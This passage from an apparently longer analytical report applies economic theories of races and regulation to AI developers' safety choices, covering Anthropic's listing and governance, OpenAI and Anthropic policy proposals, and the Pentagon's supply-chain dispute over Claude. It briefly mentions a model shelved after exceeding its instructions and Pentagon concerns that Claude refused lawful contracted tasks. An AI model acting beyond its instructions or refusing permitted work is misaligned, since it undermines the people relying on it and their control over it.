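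Anthropic had expected to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold more than planned at $83, and trading opened at $111.50. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors will not finance a developer that admits it might hold back. But investors may not have believed the admission. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also finds in it a business plan that depends on using AI to improve AI, and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, says Anthropic is asking investors to pay for a race while conceding that "capability could outpace safety".

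Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting shares that employees have yet to receive. That is about 22 times its yearly revenue at the third quarter's rate, and investors who pay that much expect a great deal of growth. They have accepted losses and a public purpose from a company that is growing very fast, but nobody knows what they would accept from a company that had deliberately stopped growing.

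### Who can decide to slow down

A listed company that gives up profit usually faces a second kind of selection, in which its share price falls and somebody buys it cheaply and replaces the managers. Anthropic's founders have largely protected the company from this. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that this makes it harder to force a merger or remove directors. Investors who are also business partners mostly hold shares without votes.

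Anthropic's seven founders own roughly an eighth of the company, including some options, but the other shareholders cannot outvote them. If a safety decision lowered the company's value by $1 billion, the founders would together lose about $128 million. They have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, so only about $26 million of the loss would come from equity they plan to keep. Founders who care about the charities will count the rest as a loss too, but the decision would still cost the founders much less than it would cost the other shareholders.

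The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate check. Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested experts in fields such as AI safety and national security. They hold no shares and elect four of the seven directors, so in principle they could install a board that would dismiss a reckless chief executive. But thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he regards its purpose as good governance in general rather than AI safety in particular. As long as most of the founders remain, Anthropic's pace depends mainly on their beliefs.

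OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace its directors. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' income, when they decide on safety and security. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests. But OpenAI's nonprofit board also had complete legal control in 2023, and pressure from employees and investors still led it to reinstate Sam Altman as CEO days after firing him.

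These arrangements allow managers to slow down but do little to make them do so. Delaware law lets stockholders sue if directors neglect the balance between profit and purpose, but gives the public no such right. Founder control can also work against safety, because it removes a constraint from shareholders and leaves the decision to the founder. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through special shares too, and The Straits Times notes that in August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue.

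Amodei wrote in a September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A founder who thought the extra time would achieve nothing could run the same company, under the same rules, at full speed. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists damage to Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business. This suggests that an individual leader matters more in AI than in a market like wheat, where one farmer's reputation has no effect on the market.

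### Employees

Skilled staff can constrain managers as much as investors do. In September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee. Losing a few dozen important researchers could hurt it more than a short delay would.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employee letter that some people in the industry credited with the August pauses, appeared in July 2026. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, but managers can see from the signatures who might resign. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and the head of Anthropic's alignment research agreed with him a day later, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. Coxon left the industry. A researcher who instead moves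 to a more careful rival puts more pressure on the old employer, because the move also strengthens the rival.

Staff do not always push for caution. In 2023 OpenAI's employees brought Altman back by threatening to leave, and many of them owned shares whose value depended on the company's survival. Anthropic's listing may also have mixed effects. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, which makes it easier to resign on principle, but those who stay own shares that a long pause might make less valuable.

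### Purposes that give way

Sceptics think that companies keep to their stated purposes only while doing so requires little sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues this from the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion in September 2023, when it first promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. By the time the promise might have stopped a valuable model, Anthropic had replaced it with goals that it publishes and grades itself. In an earlier example, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power in 2023 to a team working on how to control future AI, but the team reportedly never received it.

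The sceptics claim that when safety conflicts with the company's power, the company chooses power, and people inside it find reasons why this was the responsible choice. This could be true even if safety researchers are sincere and do good work, and executives believe what they say.

This predicts that developers will be more willing to give safety researchers computing power than to delay a release. A company can give them 5 percent of its computing power without moving a release date, but if a review delays a release, more chips can't make up the lost weeks. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July. A sceptic would expect about that much from a company that wanted good publicity and contented staff.

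Events in early September also support the sceptics. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards on Astra might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic, which was about to publish its prospectus, advertised new models that would intervene 85 percent less often in medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This is the reverse of what the two companies' reputations would suggest. The evidence is not conclusive, because a more accurate filter also intervenes less often. If most of the earlier interventions were mistakes, Anthropic gave up little safety.

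One reply is that Anthropic has made a sacrifice for a principle at least once. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge of hypocrisy because the company paid "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions in spring 2026. Its refusal to loosen its limits on military use fits that description. Anthropic risked losing government business and angering the Pentagon, and it could not have known that its app would become more popular as a result. A sceptic can still call the refusal a bid for publicity or independence. But if every sacrifice counts as a hidden investment, no decision could show that a principle mattered, and the theory predicts nothing.

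A fairer test would use decisions that a developer knew beforehand would set it back and that mostly benefited outsiders. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release, and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later he announced the six-week delay to pretraining. The delay is weak evidence against the strongest form of scepticism, because it may have set Anthropic back very little and protected its own secrets. A much longer delay while a rival visibly overtook Anthropic would be better evidence.

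### If profit maximisers ran every developer

Suppose that on 1 January 2025 every frontier developer had got a new chief executive who cared only about the company's profits but held the same beliefs about the danger as the previous one. Suppose also that the staff, customers, contracts and laws had stayed the same. Which of the recorded decisions would have been different?

A developer that cared only about profit would probably have made many of the same decisions. It would write OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals and drop Anthropic's promise to pause even if others didn't. It would shelve a model that exceeded its instructions, because businesses would not trust it with their files. It would also repair its test environments after the attack on Hugging Face, for fear of lawsuits and resignations. A coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly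 building models that could cause catastrophic harm, as Moran reports. Such a developer could even give the same speeches in favour of pacing, since if it believed in the danger it would want every rival to slow down too.

Other decisions would probably have been smaller. The new head of OpenAI would have had less reason to stop so much work in September without setting an end date. The new head of Anthropic might have sold Mythos earlier to customers it could vet, and might have improved the security of its weights in November without postponing the next model. These are guesses, and the last is especially uncertain because the postponement is estimated to have set Anthropic back by only days. The refusal of the Pentagon's demands is the decision most likely to have been different. A profit maximiser might also have refused if it expected enough customers and recruits to approve, but it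 would have had no reason to take the risk on principle.

More would change if the newcomers also had different beliefs. A chief executive who thought catastrophe very unlikely would see only lawsuits, customers and staff as reasons to be careful. Two people who both cared only about money could still disagree, as Amodei and Zuckerberg do, about whether the industry should slow down.

If people who cared only about profit had replaced Amodei and six colleagues before they left OpenAI, the market itself would have been different. The seven left over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Observer, in November 2023 Amodei rejected a proposal to merge the two companies. The replacements might never have left, or might have accepted a merger that removed a strong competitor. In Gan's baseline, adding a third developer makes each of them less willing to accept delay.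 If that is roughly right, a disagreement about safety helped create the competition that now discourages caution.

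## Economic theories of why governments regulate

Race models take a government's taxes, subsidies and limits as given. Other economic theories try to explain why governments choose such measures and to predict which laws companies will ask for. Economists first developed these theories for industries such as trucking and electricity.

### Government as a lever

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model of a planner who wants to prevent disasters and can change the price of computing power. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the developers' total performance. A disaster hurts every developer, whoever wins.

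Cheaper computing can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Suppose the odds against a disaster are 4 to 1, and a developer quadruples the computing power it uses for performance and for safety. Suppose also that the extra computing power for performance doubles performance, and that the extra computing power for safety would by itself double the odds to 8 to 1. If doubled performance divides those odds by 1.4, they still improve overall, to about 5.7 to 1. If it divides them by 4, they worsen to 2 to 1.

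The planner can also charge developers different prices for computing power. If one developer's price is low enough, its rivals can hardly compete, so it can be almost perfectly safe. A small subsidy, however, can increase the danger, because the recipient buys more performance while the race is still close. The result for large subsidies assumes that developers want performance only to beat one another. A developer that valued arriving early for its own sake would keep hurrying even when its rivals were far behind.

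Helping the most careful developer is not always the safest policy. Jensen and colleagues find that if only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, the planner should subsidise the other. But when the two differ only somewhat, subsidising the more careful one often makes a disaster more likely. When developers differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one that would lose less, because it would neglect safety more if it fell behind. They checked these claims numerically for selected values but did not prove them.

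Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also treat policy as a way to influence developers' decisions. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. A public AI project that put safety before speed could also make private developers more cautious.

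A government that followed Dziuda's advice would keep new companies out and help the existing ones. An established developer that cared only about profit might ask for the same policy, so officials who adopted it could be responding to the danger or to the developer's request.

### Harm, favours and votes

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou argued that the state can correct an externality by charging people for the harm they do to others. In the table for developers A and B, the added danger from one developer's speed does 3 units of harm to the other, so the charge would be 3, or more if it also covered harm to the public.

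Pigou described what governments should do. His argument explains what they actually do only if officials want to correct the harm. If they do, it predicts that governments will set the strictest rules for whoever endangers outsiders most and tighten them as evidence of danger grows.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler concluded that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. He started from the benefits that officials can give companies. Suppose a rule costs each of 200 million users $1 a year and earns five companies $40 million each. Each company would hire lobbyists to get the rule, but users would have little reason to fight it over $1. Economists use the term regulatory capture for regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public.

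Stigler listed the favours that industries seek from government: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, help with fixing prices, and measures against substitutes. In his example, butter producers want to suppress margarine. His theory therefore predicts barriers against newcomers and substitutes even where the barriers do not improve safety.

Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), gave voters more weight. In his model, a politician needs support from both companies and the public, so he gives the companies less than they want. Suppose a rule could raise the industry's profit by any amount x up to 36. The politician gains 8√x in support from the companies and loses x in support from voters. He does best by choosing x = 16, for a net gain of 32 − 16 = 16, compared with 48 − 36 = 12 if the companies get the full 36. If voters become twice as sensitive, he loses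 2x, and the best choice falls to 4. The theory predicts that companies will lose favours when voters start to pay attention, even if the danger has not changed.

### Why a company might ask for a rule

Companies sometimes ask for rules that raise their own costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gives one reason, which is that the rules can raise their competitors' costs even more. Suppose a law adds $1 to a large developer's cost per unit and $4 to its smaller rivals' costs, and the market price rises by $3 as a result. The large developer then earns $2 more per unit. Rules that impose fixed costs often favour large companies in this way. An audit programme that costs $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue, but half the revenue of a startup with $100 million in revenue.

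Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how groups with different motives support the same regulation. Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers wanted it to because that removed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, which served both groups. Yandle's theory predicts that the public argument for a rule will be moral while its details benefit a commercial ally. This does not imply that the Baptists were insincere or wrong about alcohol.

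A company may also act voluntarily to avoid a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models this. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 6, so the public campaigns. If companies first make voluntary improvements worth 5, the law would add only another 5, which is less than the cost of the campaign. The paper also found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states with more members of environmental groups, where the threat of a law was presumably greater. If companies have this motive, we would expect them to do more voluntarily when a law looks likely, and to oppose the law itself.

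The race models add another reason for regulation. A developer may want to slow down but be unable to do so alone without falling behind its rivals. Such a developer would have reason to ask for a limit on its own speed as well as theirs, with some way to check compliance.

Developers could agree on a limit among themselves, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists agreements to restrict output among the legal concerns, and says that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating on safety. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of cooperation the law allows. Legal uncertainty gives a developer a reason to go to Congress other than keeping newcomers out. But a cartel would also want legal permission to restrict output, so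 asking for it is weak evidence of a developer's motive.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's requests became more demanding during 2026. In June it published a blueprint for federal law, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The company wanted a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models, but without the power to approve or block them. It also wanted preemption, meaning federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

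On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and said it would support state legislation until Congress acted, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's requests included independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". The word "gates" suggests that a model that failed evaluation could be kept from release, which goes further than the June blueprint.

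The attack on Hugging Face came between the two proposals. OpenAI said it had reconsidered some state bills because of the recent jump in capabilities, which is what Pigou's theory would predict if the company and legislators were responding to greater danger. But the change of position also fits another explanation, because states were already passing their own laws and a company that expects regulation anyway has a reason to help write it.

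OpenAI's support for two Californian laws is weaker evidence of its motives than it seems. It endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 after legislators had sent them to the governor, who signed both the same day. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent evaluators, but does not require developers to hire them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, allows only registered auditors to carry out the audits it covers. Neither law slows a developer down, so a company could support both whatever its motive.

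CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed a plan to make audits compulsory. Compulsory audits would raise developers' costs, so a company trying to forestall regulation would have had reason to oppose the plan.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that could slow OpenAI itself. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures on a logarithmic scale, with about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further large changes between about 0.70 and 0.68.

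Under Pachocki's proposal, developers, including OpenAI, would promise not to cross a common limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method, in which monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Measurement would be difficult because developers test on different data and OpenAI's figures come from its own code. A company that chose the test could pick one that made its models look better than they are.

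Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that shared standards would let progress continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". They add that the September pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

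This is close to the reasoning in the race models, but the statement leaves out enforcement. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A standard without penalties would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could work in a market where each developer does best by copying its rival. A company hoping to avoid a law might also prefer a standard that nobody enforces.

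### What Anthropic asked for

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic accepted the evaluators at once and asked governments to require its rivals to do the same. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support, the difficulty Felstead describes. He also argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

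The November essay turns these ideas into five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one.
- Independent evaluators would have access like an employee's.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.
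- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards.

The waiting period is the best evidence that Anthropic wants a common rule, because it is four to six times as long as the 14 days that Anthropic imposes on itself. If Anthropic wanted only to burden its rivals, it would have proposed a rule that it already met. The proposal would fit a company that was willing to wait 14 days on its own, but 60 only if everyone else waited too.

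Amodei also rejects two favours that a captured legislature might grant developers. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to protect developers from lawsuits. Thezvi agrees with him on both. But UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and that an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the text on whether federal rules would override state rules. The reaction to the leak may therefore have influenced the essay's position.

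Other parts of the plan might cost Anthropic very little. Thezvi doubts that the required risk reports and audits would constrain companies much, because a company could satisfy the wording while ignoring the purpose. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and a separate policy of its own. He also thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A requirement that produces mostly paperwork will burden a company with few lawyers more than one with many, as Salop and Scheffman would predict.

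The theory of self-regulation explains these proposals poorly. Amodei says only a law can ensure widespread compliance, and OpenAI says voluntary commitments are no longer enough. If the companies were trying to head off legislation, as the theory holds, they would have said voluntary commitments were enough. The theory better explains the White House Accord, under which six companies accepted audits without penalties.

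Commercial motives might also explain the timing of the essays. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that the September essay was marketing for Anthropic's stock market listing, although he takes Amodei at his word. Marketing for the listing cannot easily explain the November essay, which appeared afterward. *Страх от загуба на контрол* links the November essay to the Democrats' takeover of Congress in January 2027. A company that expected the new Congress to regulate AI would want to make its own proposal first.

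### Money for elections

Political spending shows that AI companies and their investors are not a single interest group. The political action committee Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It opposes separate state rules for AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI safety. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

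The simplest form of Stigler's theory, in which one industry seeks one set of favours, does not predict this split. Salop and Scheffman's version explains it better because the same law affects companies differently. An investor that owns shares in many startups has reason to fear compliance costs, while a large developer can bear them easily. The wish for a common rule could also explain Anthropic's $20 million donation. The size of the donation cannot show how much Anthropic would sacrifice for such a rule, since the company takes in that amount in less than three hours at its third-quarter rate.

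Brockman's position is less clear. He helped fund a campaign against state AI laws and later signed a statement in favour of common safety standards. These positions are compatible if he wants one national or international standard instead of 50 state laws. Or he may have changed his mind after the accidents of 2026. The statement contained no proposal for a law, so he could sign it and still oppose state laws.

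### Protection from cheaper models

Critics say safety law would protect the leading American developers from cheap competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan website, the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam says regulation aimed at companies with many lawyers lets incumbents write the rules and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it.

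These competitors are mainly developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their models are substitutes for the big American developers' products, as margarine is for butter in Stigler's example. Several companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so the price tends to fall towards the cost of running it. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial advantage.

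A safety law could hurt open-weight developers without mentioning them. Suppose it requires every developer of a powerful model to watch for misuse and to withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Anthropic could comply at some expense, because it runs its models on computers that it controls or rents. But a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once other people have copies of its weights, so the law would effectively ban the release of powerful open-weight models.

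Amodei also supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which would raise costs for Alibaba, DeepSeek and other makers of cheap models. He says he supports them because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Alberto quotes China's *Global Times*, which saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

Defenders of regulation can reply that the same feature makes open-weight models both cheap and dangerous. If anyone can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can recall it, Pigou's theory also calls for stricter treatment. The developers' commercial interest in stricter treatment does not reduce the danger, just as bootleggers' profits did not make alcohol harmless, but it is a reason to get estimates of the danger from people who don't sell a competing product.

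Another reply comes from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues, according to UA.News, that real capture takes years and happens mostly behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public and much of the public distrusts the industry. This is a good argument about the present, and Peltzman's theory supports it, since attentive voters reduce what companies can get. It is less reassuring about the future, because an agency that sets technical thresholds and grants extensions would make many decisions that few voters follow, and it would probably hire people who know the companies well.

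OpenAI's proposal would also exempt startups, small developers and researchers, Diario TI reports, and place the obligations on a few developers with the resources to build frontier models. The exemption addresses Le Pogam's concern if it is that compliance costs will crush startups. It does not address Stokel-Walker's, because a startup that builds products on OpenAI's models is a customer, while Alibaba is a competitor. OpenAI wants international standards to cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

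### Telling protection from a common rule

Whether a limit on the speed of AI development hurts a company that supports it depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading developer scores 100 on a measure of capability, its rival scores 90, and both gain 5 points a month. The rival is two months behind. If a law slows both to 2 points a month, the gap is still 10 points, but the rival is now five months behind. The leader could welcome that law for purely commercial reasons.

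A ceiling works differently because it lets rivals catch up. If nobody may go above 110, the leader reaches the limit in two months and its rival reaches it two months later. A leader that asks for a ceiling is therefore offering to give up its lead, unless it can meet the conditions for going higher before its rivals can. This makes Pachocki's proposal stronger evidence of wanting a common rule than a general call to slow down would be, as long as OpenAI is near the front and does not already have the monitoring method it wants everyone to wait for.

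Amodei proposes both kinds of limit. His rule on safeguards works as a ceiling. The effect of his waiting period depends on which model lawmakers compare a new one with. If they use the company's own previous model, every developer waits, and the leader's advantage may grow. If they use the best model in the industry, only a developer that surpasses it waits, and its rivals can use the time to catch up.

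| What to observe | If the sponsor wants protection | If the sponsor wants a common rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt | Companies that do not compete with the sponsor | Anyone who adds little danger, including cheap competitors | OpenAI would exempt startups and researchers but wants standards for open models |
| The sponsor's own pace | No limit, or one that it already meets | A limit that slows the sponsor too | Amodei's 60 to 90 days, against Anthropic's own 14; Pachocki's common ceiling |
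| Stricter state laws and lawsuits | Federal law overrides or weakens them | No need to remove them | OpenAI sought preemption in June; Amodei opposed most of it in November, after the leak |
| The sponsor's rank changes | Support ends when the rule no longer favours the sponsor | Support continues | Amodei asked the Senate for regulation in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller |

Amodei's testimony in 2023 counts against the simplest version of the charge that incumbents support regulation to protect their position, because Anthropic had little position to protect at the time. But it was already one of the few companies training frontier models, and could have expected to benefit from a rule that kept the number small.

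A more direct test would be whether a developer lobbies to restrict a rival's open-weight model that independent evaluators have found no more dangerous, even with its safeguards removed, than the closed models already on sale. A developer that wanted only a common limit on danger would have no reason to keep that model off the market. If it lobbied for restrictions anyway, protection from competition would be the better explanation.

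## Government decisions that commercial interests do not predict

We can often guess whether a company will lobby for a law if we know how the law would affect its profits, but it is harder to predict what the government will do. In 2026 the American government declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, made it shut off its newest models for about 18 days, and then signed a voluntary safety accord with it and five other companies. Economic theories explain parts of each decision, but not why the government's treatment of Anthropic changed so much within seven months.

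### The limits Anthropic would not drop

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative website PJ Media, gives both sides' reasons. Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. On the department's side, Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Anthropic developed a version for national security work, Claude Gov, but kept the two limits, and officials worried that Claude might refuse a lawful task when commanders needed it.

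Negotiations between Anthropic and the Defense Department broke down in February. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The label lets the department remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics said its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens.

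### What a disappointed customer would do

OpenAI's deal is easy to explain as an ordinary market outcome, in which a buyer and a supplier could not agree on terms and a rival took the business. The race models also imply that one developer's refusal achieves little if another will accept the same work. The two sides of the argument dispute how far OpenAI's terms differ from what the department first asked of Anthropic, and how much Anthropic's refusal achieved depends on that difference.

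But a customer that has found a new supplier does not need to stop other companies from using the old one. The label also hurt the Pentagon, because its contractors lost a tool they might have preferred. In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos for its cybersecurity abilities.

An economist can still explain a punishment that hurts the punisher. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that a company facing a series of challengers may fight the first one at a loss to discourage the rest. Suppose the label does the department 3 units of harm, and four other suppliers would each insist on limits that do it 2 units of harm. If the label persuades half of them to drop their limits, the department avoids 4 units of harm, for a net gain of 1. The former officials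 feared this effect, arguing that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the department disliked might bring the same label.

The label could also change developers' safety decisions in other disputes. Suppose that refusing a military use costs a developer a $200 million contract. If refusing also carries a 20% chance of a label that would cost the developer $1 billion in sales to contractors, the expected loss doubles to $400 million. The government created that extra competitive pressure, so a race model would have to take it as given.

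### Two courts and two explanations

The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each label in a separate court. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled the label under the first law invalid. She also found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In her decision, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model.

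On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other label two to one. This label rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, whatever their intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that its contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought them irrelevant.

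The majority's reasoning resembles the market explanation, in which a buyer rejects a product that may not work when needed. The evidence for that concern was mixed. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivering it, so the court relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. The court also cited refusals that Anthropic had since fixed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor that openly enforces restrictions is not the kind of risk the law was about.

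Lin's reasoning implies a political motive. A company that only wanted reliable software would have had little reason to care what its former supplier said in public. The former officials also concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext, because Hegseth announced the label before his department had completed the review the law requires. Their group includes senior officials from earlier Democratic administrations, such as Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, so they may also have had political reasons to object. But the record shows that the formal decision came four days after the announcement, which makes it harder to believe that a careful study of the risk produced the decision. The department could still have been worried about reliability for some time before it wrote its reasons down.

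Both explanations may be partly right, since officials could have worried about a refusal in the middle of an operation and also resented criticism. The D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim in the case before it because it thought the exclusion resulted from the contract dispute, but it said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law.

The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings since 2018 in which a panel sided with the executive. Until the court grants one, contractors that use Claude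 in work for the department risk breaking their contracts. Other parts of the federal government may still buy Claude.

Regulatory capture does not easily explain this dispute, since the government damaged one of the country's most valuable AI companies. The label was not clearly a favour to OpenAI, since OpenAI could win the contract without it and nobody has shown that OpenAI asked for it. The wider industry also had reason to worry. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling on behalf of computer and communications companies for leaving contractors unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

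### A review before release

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic over safeguards, other officials were starting to worry that AI had too few safeguards. For months the administration had dismissed AI's national security risks and mostly tried to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in attitude to April, when Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do in cybersecurity.

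On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that lets the government review powerful AI models before their public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. Trump was due to sign that version in May but delayed after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, according to a consultant cited by the trade site PPC Land. The signed order allows 30 days. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it.

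Lobbying explains the shorter review well, because a developer loses sales each week it waits. It does not explain why a government that had been dismissing the danger wanted a review at all. Companies had been asking for various safety rules since 2023, so their requests cannot explain a change in spring 2026. The new evidence about Mythos is a better explanation, and it fits Pigou's theory that governments act to reduce harm. Anthropic supplied that evidence when it announced the model's abilities and held the model back.

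### Eighteen days without Fable 5

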